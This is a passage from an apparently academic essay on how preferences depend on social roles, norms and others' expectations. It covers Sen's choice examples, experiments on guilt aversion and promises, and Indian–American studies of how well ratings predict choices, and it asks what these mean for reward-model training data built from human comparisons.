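
A role is a social position, such as daughter, host or manager, that carries obligations and shapes what its holder has reason to choose. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. His example is a guest at a garden party who can see which chair is the most comfortable. The guest would be delighted if the host put him in it. Left to choose for himself, he takes a less comfortable one:

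host chooses: comfortable chair ≻ plain chair

guest chooses: plain chair ≻ comfortable chair

The guest seems to have contradicted himself if one looks only at where he ends up sitting, which Sen calls the culmination outcome. Sen's comprehensive outcome also includes how the result came about. Lanzi (2004), in *On Contextually Embedded Choices*, lists what else can matter in such an outcome, including the urgency of the choice, the menu of options and the chooser's social position. The menu matters, for example, to someone who would take an apple from a full bowl but leaves the last one.

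Lanzi borrows a related distinction from the philosopher John Broome between the object of a preference, which is what the person gets, and its causes, which include the life the person leads. Theorists represent both with pairs (x, k), where x is the object and k describes the chooser. A woman who runs a company might want her brother to get a job there when she thinks as his sister, but want the strongest candidate to get it when she thinks as the manager. Ben's choice in the job-abroad case is also of this type, since he made it as an adviser and not for himself.

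### What each kind does to a fixed ranking

The table shows whether each kind of preference is private, whether it forms an ordering, and whether it is stable, meaning it stays the same from one occasion to the next when the options are the same.

| Kind of dependence | Stable? | Private? | An ordering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | Yes, if her concern for the other person is steady | Yes, although what she evaluates includes another's welfare | Yes |
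| Commitment | It can be, since a duty may outlast a taste | Not if the reason is another person's wish | One for welfare and another for choice |
| Norm-conditional preference | No, it reverses if others stop conforming or expecting her to | No | Yes, while her beliefs about others hold |
| Expectation-dependent utility | No, it can reverse when she thinks others expect more or less | No | Yes, at any given expectation |
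| Role-dependent ranking | Only within a role | No, if others' presence or claims define the role | One for each role |

Sympathy fits a fixed ranking because w + a · v gives each option a single number, and ranking options by a number can't produce a cycle. If the parents fall ill, v changes and the daughter may change her mind, but her options have changed too, since moving now means leaving ill parents. A score that depends on the prompt and the answer can represent her preference if the prompt describes the parents' situation.

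Commitment is difficult to represent when one ordering has to serve several purposes. Sen complains that economists use a single ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise what she thinks she should do and describe what she actually does. He writes that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". *Rational Fools* instead proposes a richer structure with metarankings, or rankings of rankings. The daughter might have one ranking based on her own comfort, another that includes sympathy for her parents and a third based on duty. She might rank the third highest, as the one she would most like to live by.

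In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, Hausman (2005) shares much of Sen's view of how people choose but rejects this remedy. He would keep a single concept of preference and study the many factors that determine it. In his terms, a daughter who stays because of duty prefers to stay, and duty partly explains her preference. This preserves the ordering, but "she prefers to stay" no longer implies that staying is better for her. A developer who follows Hausman can call the scores preferences but needs a further argument to claim that high-scoring answers serve people's interests.

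When preferences depend on norms, expectations or roles, a person can have a consistent ordering on every occasion and make no mistakes, yet their recorded choices can still form a circle. Suppose the daughter has a third option, a job in a nearby city, which is worth 8.5 to her and provides her parents with 3 units of care. If they expect 2 units, moving abroad is worth 9, the nearby city 8.5 and staying 7. If they expect 5, staying is worth 7, the nearby city 6.5 and moving abroad 6. In a month when she thinks they expect 2, she picks abroad over the nearby city, and the nearby city over staying. A month later, she thinks they expect 5 and picks staying over abroad, which completes the circle.

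She also reported her preferences honestly. This distinguishes a relational preference from one that a person hides under pressure, as Carla did when she picked the answer she thought her supervisor would favour.

### Experiments on guilt

The guilt model implies that a person will do more for someone if she thinks he expects more, even when the options stay the same. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested this in a two-player game. Player A chooses whether to stay out or trust player B. If A stays out, each gets $5. If A trusts B, B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gives B $10 and gives A a five-in-six chance of $12, which is worth $10 on average.

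In the procedure described in *Trust and Guilt Aversion* (Battigalli, 2025), A also learns only their own payoff, so A can't tell whether a payoff of zero resulted from bad luck or B's choice. B commits in advance to a choice that applies if A decides to trust, so the researchers observe a decision from every B.

If B cares only about money, B takes the $14. An A who foresees this stays out, and both end up with $5 when they could have had $10 on average. Guilt can change the result. Suppose B has a θ of 1 and thinks A assigns a probability of p to B rolling. A then expects an average of 10p dollars, and taking the $14 leaves A short by that amount. B does better to roll if 14 − 10p is less than 10, or when p is above 0.4. A message from B saying "I will roll" doesn't change any payoff, but if A believes it and B knows this, p rises and taking the $14 becomes less attractive.

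Charness and Dufwenberg let players send messages and recorded their beliefs. Promises increased cooperation, and the evidence was consistent with people trying to live up to others' expectations to avoid guilt. Being observed by the experimenters does not seem to explain the effect. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure, which prevented the experimenters from linking decisions to individuals, and found results statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

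It is harder to show that B's beliefs about A's expectations cause B's choices. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so a generous B may suppose that A expects generosity. The belief would then accompany the choice without causing it. *Testing Guilt Aversion* raises this objection and addresses it with two trust games and a dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has no say. The researchers told the decision-makers what their partners had said they expected, which left little room for guessing. The link between expectations and generosity then almost disappeared.

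That result is inconclusive because expectations can affect people in opposite ways. If A trusts B while expecting little in return, A's trust looks especially kind, so a B who likes to repay kindness will share more, while a guilt-averse B will share less because A expects less. In a group with both types, the average effect could be close to zero even though expectations affect nearly everyone. Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure of belief–dependent preferences in a trust game*, allowed for both motives when they estimated individual players' preferences. The players differed, but guilt aversion was the most common motive, and disclosing these preferences shifted choices and beliefs in the direction the theory predicts.

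People may also keep a promise simply because they made it. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, separated a promise from the expectations it creates by giving some players a new partner after messages had been sent. The new partner might expect just as much because of a promise from someone else, but the player had promised that partner nothing. Vanberg found that changed expectations could not account for the effect of promises and concluded that people have a preference for keeping their word for its own sake, which could be commitment in Sen's terms.

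Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, found evidence that points the other way. When they replaced free-form messages with a bare promise that players could choose to send, players behaved much as they did when they could send no message. If giving one's word were enough, the bare promise should have worked about as well as a promise in the player's own words. They take their results to favour guilt aversion on the whole, with some support for a dislike of lying. The two studies are compatible if a promise in one's own words both raises expectations and creates a stronger sense of obligation.

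A norm could produce the same pattern. Someone who has internalised a norm of sharing will tend to share, and may also assume that others expect it. *A survey of belief-based guilt aversion in trust and dictator games* (Cartwright, 2019) concludes that the evidence is consistent with guilt aversion, but that guilt aversion is difficult to distinguish from an internalised norm.

The most recent challenge is Stringhi's *Guilt and Fairness* (2026), which used a test that did not rely on what players say about their beliefs. He doubled the first player's initial allocation. Guilt aversion and inequity aversion, the dislike of unequal payoffs, predict opposite effects of this change on sharing. The proportion of second players who shared fell from 44.1% to 20.3%, and the proportion of first players who trusted fell from 34.4% to 14.1%. Inequity aversion predicts the fall in sharing, particularly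 if second players dislike ending up with less than the other person. Guilt may still have contributed, because players in the changed game also thought that others expected less sharing from them.

Inequity aversion is compatible with a fixed ranking, because a player who dislikes having less than her partner can still rank every possible pair of payoffs once and for all. If it fully explained behavior in trust games, those games would give little reason to doubt that people have fixed rankings. Stringhi changed the payoffs, but in the 2006 experiment players became more cooperative after messages that left every payoff the same, which inequity aversion alone can't explain. Guilt, a preference for keeping one's word and a norm that depends on others' expectations could each explain it, and in all three cases the choice would depend on more than the payoffs.

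These experiments involve anonymous strangers and small sums of money, so they can't show how strongly parents' expectations weigh on a daughter. The guilt formula's linear form may also be wrong. In dictator games, Khalmetski (2016), Balafoutas and Fornwagner (2017) and Danilov and colleagues (2021) found that people gave more as they thought the recipient expected more, up to a point, and then gave less. Under the formula, moving is worth only 2 to a daughter whose parents expect 9 units of care, so she should be more likely to stay than one whose parents expect 5. If she reacts as the players in those games did, she may instead decide that her parents are asking too much and take the job.

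## Evidence that people do not always choose what they like most

In the trust games, researchers had to infer what players wanted from what they did. Psychologists who compare cultures have used a more direct method, asking people to rate how much they like each of several things and later to choose among them. Preference–choice consistency is how often people choose the option they rated highest. In the main experiments with American and Indian participants, it ranged from 62% to 87%.

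Sen pointed out that if a theorist defines a preference as whatever a person picks, nobody can ever choose against her preferences. A separate rating of liking avoids this problem because it lets researchers observe such a choice. But the experiments measure liking, which is narrower than preference in Hausman's sense. A daughter who stays at home out of duty prefers to stay, in his sense, even though she would enjoy a job abroad more.

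### Two ideas of a good choice

In 2003 the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama described two models of agency, or widely shared ideas about how a good person acts. In the disjoint model, good actions follow from a person's own preferences and goals, independently of other people. In the conjoint model, they respond to obligations, roles and what others expect, and preferences are themselves "interpersonally anchored". Someone who follows the disjoint model expresses herself by choosing what she likes, while someone who follows the conjoint model may see nothing admirable in that, and may think that acting well sometimes requires her to set her preferences aside.

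The psychologist Joan Miller argues that people in cultures with a conjoint model feel that they are acting freely when they act from duty. She and a colleague asked people whether they were as responsible for helping someone they disliked as someone they liked. American participants felt more responsible for people they liked, while Indian participants felt obliged to help everyone. In *Are the motivational effects of autonomy-supportive conditions universal?*, Tripathi, Cervone and Savani (2018) had people judge messages meant to motivate workers. Indians were far more likely than Americans to prefer a message about obligations to one about personal choice.

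Savani, Markus and Conner (2008), in *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide?*, associate the disjoint model with middle-class North America and the conjoint model with India. They see both models as part of institutions and everyday practices as much as of individual minds, not as personality traits. They add that one person may take part in several settings with different ideas of how to act.

In *Preferences Don't Have to Be Personal*, Riemer, Shavitt and colleagues (2014) imagine two mothers shopping with their daughters for clothes to wear to a family event. The American mother keeps asking her daughter which styles and colours she prefers. The Chinese mother asks the shop assistant what most other people are buying. The usual theory of attitudes, which Riemer and colleagues call person-centric, treats an attitude as a personal preference and norms as outside influences on it. On this theory,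 going along with others takes effort because a person has to suppress what she really wants.

Riemer and colleagues propose an alternative, the normative-contextual model, in which other people's views are part of a person's attitude from the start. A girl may like a dress partly because her family will like it, without overriding a private preference for something else. They expect such attitudes mainly outside the Western middle class, but also in Western settings that direct people's attention to others, including some workplaces.

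Suppose a girl likes a dress when she shops with her mother but not when she shops with her friends. A person-centric researcher would suspect a poor measurement, much as the Bradley–Terry model treats a reversed choice as noise. On the normative-contextual view, her attitude changes to fit the setting, and researchers should measure how it varies.

Preference–choice consistency can't detect every relational preference. If others' views shape what a person likes, she can choose her top-rated item every time and still have no private preference. The measure detects only influences that affect her choice without affecting her earlier rating in the same way.

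### Similar tastes, different choices

Savani, Markus and Conner ran six studies with students in Mumbai and northern California. They deliberately chose similar groups. The Indian students attended prestigious colleges, came from middle- and upper-class families, and shopped for much the same things as the Californians.

The first study measured liking alone. Ninety Indian and 88 North American students rated pictures of 72 items, such as chairs, shirts and umbrellas, on a four-point scale, and then rated them all again. North Americans gave the same rating both times for 63% of items and Indians for 60%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two groups rated the items about equally fast. The Indians spread their ratings slightly more widely, although Savani and his co-authors had expected the North Americans to have more sharply differentiated tastes.

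In the next study, students picked the item they liked most from each of 36 sets of four. Indians took 4.3 seconds on average and North Americans took 3.8. To check that the Indian students weren't simply slow at tasks with several pictures, the researchers asked another group in Mumbai either to choose a pair of shoes for themselves or to find the pair without laces. Finding the pair without laces took about a second less. This shows Indian students could respond faster, but spotting missing laces is probably easier for anyone, and the researchers did not give Americans this task.

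In the third study, thirty students from each country rated 64 items, then imagined that they could have one item from each of 16 sets of four. North Americans chose their top-rated item in 73% of trials and Indians in 63%. In the fourth study, students rated five black gel pens on six questions about their look, ink and so on, then took one home. Of 49 North Americans, 84% took the pen they had rated highest, compared with 62% of 60 Indians.

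The Indian students' ratings were thus about as stable as the North Americans', but they predicted choices less well. Choice data alone would hide this. Suppose someone who had only the pen choices fitted scores to them using Luce's rule, the extension of Bradley–Terry to more than two options. If the four other pens share one score, the favourite's score must exceed it by

North Americans: ln(4 × 0.84 / 0.16) = 3.04

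Indians: ln(4 × 0.62 / 0.38) = 1.88

Although these scores suggest that the Indian students cared less about which pen they got, their ratings differed more from pen to pen than the North Americans' did. A model fitted only to choices can't distinguish a weak liking from a strong one that has less influence on what a person does.

One possible explanation for the result that doesn't involve culture is that the ratings measured Indian students' likings less accurately. This is less likely because, with real pens, the six answers about each pen agreed with one another about equally well in both groups. But agreement within one sitting doesn't show that students would have given the same ratings later. The evidence for stability comes from the first study, in which different people rated pictures. Some of the misses in both groups must also reflect changes in liking, since students changed more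 than a third of their ratings when they saw the items again.

Ties are another possible problem. On a four-point scale, several items in a set often share the top rating, and a person who spreads her ratings less has more ties and so more ways to appear consistent. Savani and his co-authors also ranked the items in each set, giving tied items their average rank. Random choice would average 2.5 on this measure, and a lower number means a closer match with the ratings. North Americans averaged 2.19 and Indians 2.36. Ties worsen a person's score here, since choosing one of two joint favourites scores 1.5 rather than 1, but the North Americans' choices still matched their ratings more closely. Both averages are close to the random one, which suggests that ties were common and that pictures of cups and umbrellas are a weak test. The pens are a better test, because averaging six answers leaves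 few ties.

To test whether the Indian students had avoided the most expensive-looking pen out of modesty, the researchers had 102 more Indian students estimate what each pen cost. Liking predicted which pen these students chose, but estimated cost did not, and 67% took their favourite.

The last two studies looked at how much people value choosing for themselves. In one, an experimenter let some students keep the pen they had picked, but told others that theirs was the last of its kind and replaced it with another. In the other, the experimenter handed some students a pen that he had chosen. North Americans liked their pens more when they had chosen them, while Indians liked chosen and assigned pens equally.

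Savani and his co-authors could not explain why the link between liking and choice was weaker in India. If Indians choose with others in mind, making other people more salient should affect that link. The researchers ran five further experiments in which Indian participants circled "I" or "we" in a story; described their own or their friends' preferences; chose alone or while a friend monitored them; chose alone or in a pair; or chose for themselves or for a friend who was watching. None of this changed how closely participants' choices matched their ratings. In the monitoring experiment, the friend saw the ratings as well as the choices, so her presence may have shifted both together and left the match between them unchanged.

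Another study by members of the same group found that an item's practicality predicted Indians' choices better than it predicted North Americans' choices. A student who prefers the look of a pretty umbrella but takes a sturdy one may have reasons that don't involve anyone else. Low consistency between what people like and what they choose is therefore evidence of a relational preference only if something about other people raises or lowers it.

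### Choosing under a norm

Savani, Wadhwa and colleagues (2015), in *When Norms Loom Larger Than the Self*, tested whether norms lead people to choose something other than what they like most. They first asked online participants in both countries about Rita, a young professional who chooses clothes, food and music either only by what she likes or by also considering what is practical and how others would see her choices. Participants rated how favourably most people in their society would view her, from 1 to 7. Rita averaged 5.54 when she followed only her taste and 6.00 when she considered the other factors, with no significant difference between the countries. The researchers interpret this as a shared norm against choosing by taste alone. If so, the norm is mild, since participants expected society to view Rita favourably in both versions.

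The norm seemed the same in both places, so Savani, Wadhwa and colleagues proposed that Indians are more motivated to follow it. They tested this in three experiments. In each, participants rated items before anything drew their attention to norms.

In the first study, 53 students at Stanford and 59 in Bangalore made 16 choices among everyday items and said after each one whether it had been easy or difficult. For half of them, the screen showed a drawing of smiling eyes under "easy" and frowning eyes under "difficult". The eyes were meant to make people feel faintly watched. Indians who saw the eyes chose a top-rated item 68% of the time, compared with 75% for those who didn't, or about one choice fewer in 16. Americans went from 83% to 87%, not a significant change.

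The second experiment, run online with 234 Americans and 272 Indians, stated the norm outright. After rating 40 pairs of shoes, participants typed out a paragraph of about 100 words, supposedly to test their typing. One version of the paragraph said that their compatriots admire people who follow their own preferences. The other said that their compatriots think badly of people who consider only their own preferences. Participants then chose from ten sets of four pairs.

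In the third experiment, 396 Americans and 379 Indians filled in a questionnaire about their values and received false feedback. Some were told that their values were very unlike those of the average person in their country, which earlier research suggests makes people want to fit in. Others were told that they were very typical, which tends to make people want to stand out. If the norm is to look beyond one's own taste, people who want to fit in should choose their favourites less often.

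| Experiment | Condition | Americans | Indians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | No eyes | 83% | 75% |
| Eyes | Eyes on screen | 87% | 68% |
| Stated norm | Society approves of following one's taste | 75% | 71% |
| Stated norm | Society disapproves of following only one's taste | 75% | 65% |
| Motivation | To stand out | 76% | 72% |
| Motivation | To fit in | 74% | 65% |

Only the Indian participants showed significant changes, and all of theirs were significant. The stated-norm experiment had no group that typed a neutral paragraph, so we can't tell whether one paragraph lowered consistency or the other raised it. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, although that would apply to the Americans too. Indian participants who had typed the disapproving paragraph reported paying less attention to their own preferences, which suggests that they weren't choosing at random.

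Other experiments have shown that norms affect whether Americans litter or waste electricity, and Savani, Wadhwa and colleagues don't claim that Americans ignore norms. Their participants had just said what they liked, so a norm could change their choices only if it was strong enough to overcome any wish to act consistently with what they had said.

These experiments closely resemble the setting in which a reward model is trained. The shoes were the same in both conditions, and the participants had rated them under the same instructions. Their choices depended on a paragraph they had typed, which a dataset of shoes and choices would omit.

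### The opposite result in Japan

*Do You Always Choose What You Like?* (Uchida et al., 2017) found that images of a watching face made Japanese participants' choices more consistent with their preferences. Psychologists usually describe Japan, like India, as an interdependent culture, where people think of themselves largely through their relationships. Interdependence alone therefore does not seem to explain why such images lowered consistency in India.

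The experiment was nearly the same as the one with the eyes, with 42 students at Columbia University and 51 in Japan. It measured the rank of the chosen item, reversed so that 4 is best and random choice averages 2.5. Without faces on the screen, Japanese students averaged 2.71 and Americans 2.94. With schematic faces, Japanese students averaged 2.89 and Americans 2.88.

Uchida and colleagues had predicted this. They argue that many Japanese people become most aware of what they like when others are present, so seeing a face helps them choose what they like. They cite earlier research in which Japanese participants more readily described themselves by personality traits when asked about themselves in a particular setting, such as school, than when simply asked who they were.

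A survey of several hundred people each in Japan and the United States checked whether the Japanese students might have been afraid of looking inconsistent. Japanese respondents worried less than Americans about acting against their stated opinions in front of others. That makes fear of embarrassment a less likely explanation, though a general questionnaire can't show what the students were thinking during the experiment.

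Uchida and colleagues suggest that Indians moved the other way because norms are stronger in India and further from people's own tastes, so a reminder of other people draws them away from what they like. They did not measure how far the norms are from those tastes. Until someone does, researchers who know that a person is "interdependent" can infer that other people may affect that person's choice, but can't predict in which direction.

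In a standard experiment on how choosing affects preferences, participants rank several items, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank all the items again. Americans usually move the chosen item up and the rejected one down, as if to justify the choice. In 2004 Kitayama and colleagues reported that Japanese participants did this only when something brought other people to mind, such as a question about others' preferences or schematic drawings of eyes. Social cues made the American participants justify their choices less.

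The economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that this kind of experiment has a flaw. A first ranking always contains some error. If a person likes one of two items more but ranks them close together, she will tend to choose the one she likes more, and her second ranking will tend to favour it too, even if choosing it didn't change how much she likes it. This effect should be weaker in people whose choices depend less on what they like. Some of the difference that looked like a lack of self-justification in Japan may therefore have come from a weaker link between what people there liked and what they chose.

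Research with children points to a similar role for other people. In 1999 Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper compared how children worked on tasks, including anagrams, that they had chosen themselves or that someone else had chosen. According to Riemer and colleagues, European American children were more motivated when they followed their own preferences, and Asian American children when they followed those of people close to them. All the children lived in the United States, so the contrast was between families in one country.

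### Whether others change what people want or override it

When a norm lowers consistency, a person may still like her top-rated shoes best but choose others because she thinks she should, which resembles what Sen called commitment. Or the norm may have changed what she likes since she rated the shoes, which fits the normative-contextual model. The 2015 experiments can't show which happened, because participants didn't rate the items again after choosing. Savani, Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge this and cite experiments in Singapore in which people who wanted to fit in came to prefer what they believed others would find familiar.

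The clearest evidence for the first explanation concerns authority. In *Deference in Indians' Decision Making* (2012), Savani, Michael Morris and N. V. R. Naidu asked Indians and Americans to think about what an authority figure or their peers expected, and then to choose clothes or courses. According to Columbia Business School, the course choices were rigged so that one option sounded fun, such as networking, and the other sounded very technical, such as modelling software cycles. Many more Indians than Americans chose the technical course after thinking about which one their manager would prefer, but there was no such difference when they thought about what their peers would prefer.

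In a further study, reminding Indian participants of authority figures changed their choices but not their evaluations of the options. In another, it changed what they felt they should do but not what they wanted to do. Indian participants who went against the authority's wishes felt guiltier.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people adopt others' views without struggle. Riemer and colleagues cite the same research to support their model because it shows Indians doing what authority figures expect, regardless of their own preferences. But if the participants had absorbed the authority's view into their own attitudes, their evaluations should have changed along with their choices. They behaved more like Carla, the rater who picked the answer she expected her supervisor to favour, than like someone who had come to share the supervisor's opinion.

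The model may still hold for other kinds of influence. A manager's wishes are a demand from someone with power, whereas the Chinese mother wanted to know what people in general were wearing, and the experiments in Singapore suggest that this kind of influence can change what people like. Both kinds can affect the same person when she rates answers for training data. If a supervisor changes only her choices, asking her separately how much she likes each answer could reveal that she chose one she liked less. But if her family's views have shaped what she likes, her ratings and choices will agree, and neither will show that her preference depends on anyone else.

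### How strong the evidence is

The difference between Indian and American consistency had a p-value of about 0.001 for the pictures and 0.01 for the pens. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. In the 2015 eyes experiment, the difference among students who saw no eyes was in the same direction, 83% to 75%, but the p-value was 0.10. The difference is probably real, but the 22-point gap found for pens may be an overestimate.

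The claim that social cues affect one group more than the other is less secure. It depends on a test of whether the effects differ between countries, and in the four experiments with eyes, faces, stated norms and the wish to fit in, the p-values for that test were 0.026, 0.023, 0.035 and 0.037. All four are between 0.02 and 0.05, but if an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only about one significant result in seven should fall in that range. A likely explanation is that the experiments were too small to detect the effects reliably and that significant results are easier to publish. If so, the true effects are smaller than the reported ones. There is better evidence that norms affect Indian participants when they are considered separately from Americans, with p-values of 0.009 for the stated norm and below 0.001 for the wish to fit in.

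Researchers have also disputed whether pictures of eyes affect behaviour. Two 2017 meta-analyses by Stefanie Northover and colleagues found that such images don't make people more generous, although a later review by other researchers concluded that they reduce antisocial behaviour. The result from Bangalore is especially surprising because monitoring by a real friend had made no difference to Indian participants in the earlier experiments. The stated-norm and motivation experiments are better evidence because they don't depend on pictures of eyes.

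These studies are also not fully independent. Savani led the 2008, 2012 and 2015 studies, and Uchida co-wrote the 2015 paper. Replications by other groups would be more useful than another experiment with the same pictures.

The participants in the 2008 studies and in the experiments with eyes and faces were students, and those in the stated-norm and motivation experiments were online workers. Savani, Markus and Conner limit their conclusions to everyday purchases by young, educated city dwellers. The gap could be smaller for choices with higher stakes, because people may insist on their own taste when it matters, or larger, because other people also have more at stake. One survey suggests that it may be larger. About half of Indian respondents said they would marry someone who had every quality they wanted but whom they did not love, compared with 5% of Americans, although the question was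 hypothetical.

The Americans in these studies were also mostly middle-class. An earlier experiment found that working-class European Americans, like the students in Mumbai, did not like a pen more when they had chosen it themselves. *Social Class Differences in Consumer Choices* (Na, 2016) found that working-class Americans adjusted their choices to other people's preferences, while middle-class Americans misjudged other people's preferences as matching their own choices. When Na led participants to think of themselves as more independent or more connected to others, their choices changed accordingly, whatever their class. The American group in the experiment with faces was also ethnically mixed, with 18 of its 42 students describing themselves as East or South Asian.

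*Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds* (Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues, 2025) is the largest challenge to the contrast between independent and interdependent cultures. The researchers presented everyday dilemmas to 3,517 adults in 12 countries, including members of two Indigenous communities in the Amazon. In one, a man can afford either an orchard or a herd of animals for his family. In another, a farmer must decide whether to sacrifice his own harvest to help his neighbour. Participants said whether they would follow their gut feeling, think it through alone, take their friends' advice or go with the most common advice from strangers.

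In every sample, most people preferred to rely on themselves. In the first stage of the study, the share ranged from 69% in China to 87% in Slovakia. Samples that described themselves as more interdependent were more open to advice. Differences between samples accounted for only 3% of the variation in answers, while differences between individuals accounted for 20%. Grossmann and colleagues conclude that researchers should move beyond dividing cultures into independent and interdependent ones.

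Grossmann and colleagues' result counts against any theory that people in interdependent cultures like to hand their decisions to others. It is less of a problem for the conjoint model, because a farmer who decides alone, or a daughter who asks nobody whether to take a job abroad, may still be thinking the whole time about what others expect. Grossmann and colleagues suggest that asking for advice can itself burden other people or create new obligations. The study also relied on imagined dilemmas, and participants may have given the answer that sounded more competent. When participants predicted what most people in their own culture would do, they expected others to ask friends about as often as to decide alone.

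Little of the variation is between samples, so developers have little reason to use a rater's country as a stand-in for how she makes decisions. Two people from Delhi may differ far more than the averages for India and Canada do.

### From pens to chatbot answers

None of these experiments asked people to compare chatbot answers. Large multi-country datasets of such comparisons can show whether raters in different places favour different answers, but not whether people choose the answers they like most. PRISM, the 2024 dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent scores, covers about 1,500 people from 75 countries. The Community Alignment dataset, released in 2025, has nearly 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries.

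In PRISM, participants scored several models' answers to their opening message, and the conversation continued with the model that scored highest, so the choice could not differ from the scores. A dataset that contains only comparisons has no separate rating of how much the person liked each answer. Neither PRISM nor Community Alignment has the same person judge the same answers in different roles or before different audiences. If Indian and American raters chose differently, the cause could be taste, a norm, the language of the prompts or how they understood their instructions.

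It is hard to predict whether the weaker link between liking and choice would carry over to raters. A rater doesn't keep the answer she picks, so picking answer A resembles rating a cup more than choosing a pen. The Indian and American students differed little in how they rated cups, and Savani, Markus and Conner suggest that this is because ratings, unlike choices, have no consequences. But a rater also works for a company that sets the rules and may check her answers. In the research on deference, thinking about a manager's wishes changed what Indian participants chose but not their opinion of the options.

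## Whether a fuller description of the options restores a fixed ranking

Defenders of a fixed ranking answer cases like the daughter who would move abroad one month and stay at home the next with redescription, which makes apparently inconsistent choices consistent by putting more of the situation into the description of each option. They argue that a person reverses a choice only if something that matters to her has changed, and that this change can be added to the description of her options. Under the longer description, the daughter faced different options on the two occasions, so she reversed nothing, and a single ranking of fully described options covers all her choices. If so, wants that depend on family, role or expectations pose no special problem and only require more detail.

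### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote his best-known case. A guest at a dinner table sees one apple left in the fruit basket. She would like it, but she behaves decently and takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one:

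from {nothing, apple 1} she picks nothing

from {nothing, apple 1, apple 2} she picks apple 1

A preference between x and y is independent of other options if it doesn't depend on what else the person could choose. If someone with such preferences picks x from a large set, she will also pick x from any smaller set that contains it, because she loses only options she had rejected. The guest breaks this condition when she takes apple 1 from the larger set and leaves it in the smaller one. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, call the condition more basic than transitivity. If it fails, no single "better than" relation between the options, transitive or circular, can explain the choices.

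Luce's rule, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to larger sets, includes a numerical version of the condition, that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. Suppose that when the basket holds one apple, the guest takes it one time in ten, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of taking nothing. The odds are the same for a second, identical apple. With both apples in the basket, the rule therefore predicts that she takes nothing 9 times in 11, or about 82% of the time, but she usually takes an apple.

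Comparisons for reward models usually contain only two answers, so a dependence on the alternatives would show up in the data as a cycle of preferences. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains. Cowardice matters to him only when he is choosing between those two. A standard reward model scores each answer separately, so it can't represent preferences like Maurice's.

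### Learning from a menu and obeying a norm

Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described an earlier case in 1957. A waiter offers a customer steak or fish, and the customer orders fish. The waiter comes back to say that frog's legs and fried snails are also available. The customer doesn't want either, but he changes his order to steak because he believes that only good restaurants serve such dishes and that only good restaurants can cook steak.

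The diner and the dinner guest break the same condition, but *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) distinguishes the two cases. The diner cares about the quality of his steak, which one can describe without mentioning the menu. The longer menu only gives him evidence about that quality. Suppose a good steak is worth 10 to him, fish 6 and a bad steak 0. If he thinks the kitchen has a 50% chance of being good, steak is worth 5 on average and he orders fish. If seeing frog's legs on the menu raises that chance to 80%, steak is worth 8 and he orders steak. The values of 10, 6 and 0 stay the same, so his ranking is fixed and only his opinion of the kitchen has changed.

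The guest follows a norm against taking the last fruit of its kind; she doesn't learn anything from the second apple. One can't state that norm without referring to what else is in the basket.

Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, points out that cases of learning are weaker counterexamples because they depend on the order of events. He discusses a person who would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would stay at home if the acquaintance also offered cocaine. If she hears about the cocaine first, she will turn down a later invitation to tea alone, and her choices will be consistent. Similarly, the diner would presumably still order steak if the waiter took the frog's legs off the menu again. But the guest would go back to leaving the single apple, however many full baskets she had seen.

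Researchers could use the same test on raters. A rater who switches from answer A to answer B after reading answer C may have learned from C that A gets the tax rules wrong. If so, she should still choose B after C is removed.

### One ranking for both baskets

To redescribe the guest's options, one splits "taking an apple" in two:

an apple with another left ≻ nothing ≻ the last apple

This ranking fits both of her choices. The same method works for a daughter who would take a job abroad while her brother lives near their parents but would turn it down after he has left. She prefers moving if someone remains with their parents and staying if nobody does.

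The added detail needn't mention manners or duty. In another of Sen's cases, a person always takes the second-largest slice of cake, so which slice she takes depends on what else is on the plate. Baccelli and Mongin credit Neumann (2007) with suggesting that the slices be described as "largest", "next-to-largest" and so on. Under those labels, which refer only to size, she makes the same choice every time.

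Bossert and Suzumura keep the short description and restore a fixed ranking by treating the norm as removing options. On their account, the guest always prefers an apple to nothing, but the norm forbids her to take the last apple, so that option is left out of the comparison. Bhattacharyya and his co-authors object that this assumes people never break a norm. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango at a party, though he would leave the last pear. Fuller descriptions allow a fixed ranking that fits his choices, with "the last mango" above "nothing" and "the last pear" below it.

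Both accounts fit the guest's choices equally well but differ on what she wants. For Bossert and Suzumura, she wants the single apple but a norm stops her from taking it, whereas under redescription she would rather go without. The experiments on deference to managers also raised the question of whether other people change what someone wants or override it, and making progress on it required measuring what people wanted separately.

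### When any difference counts

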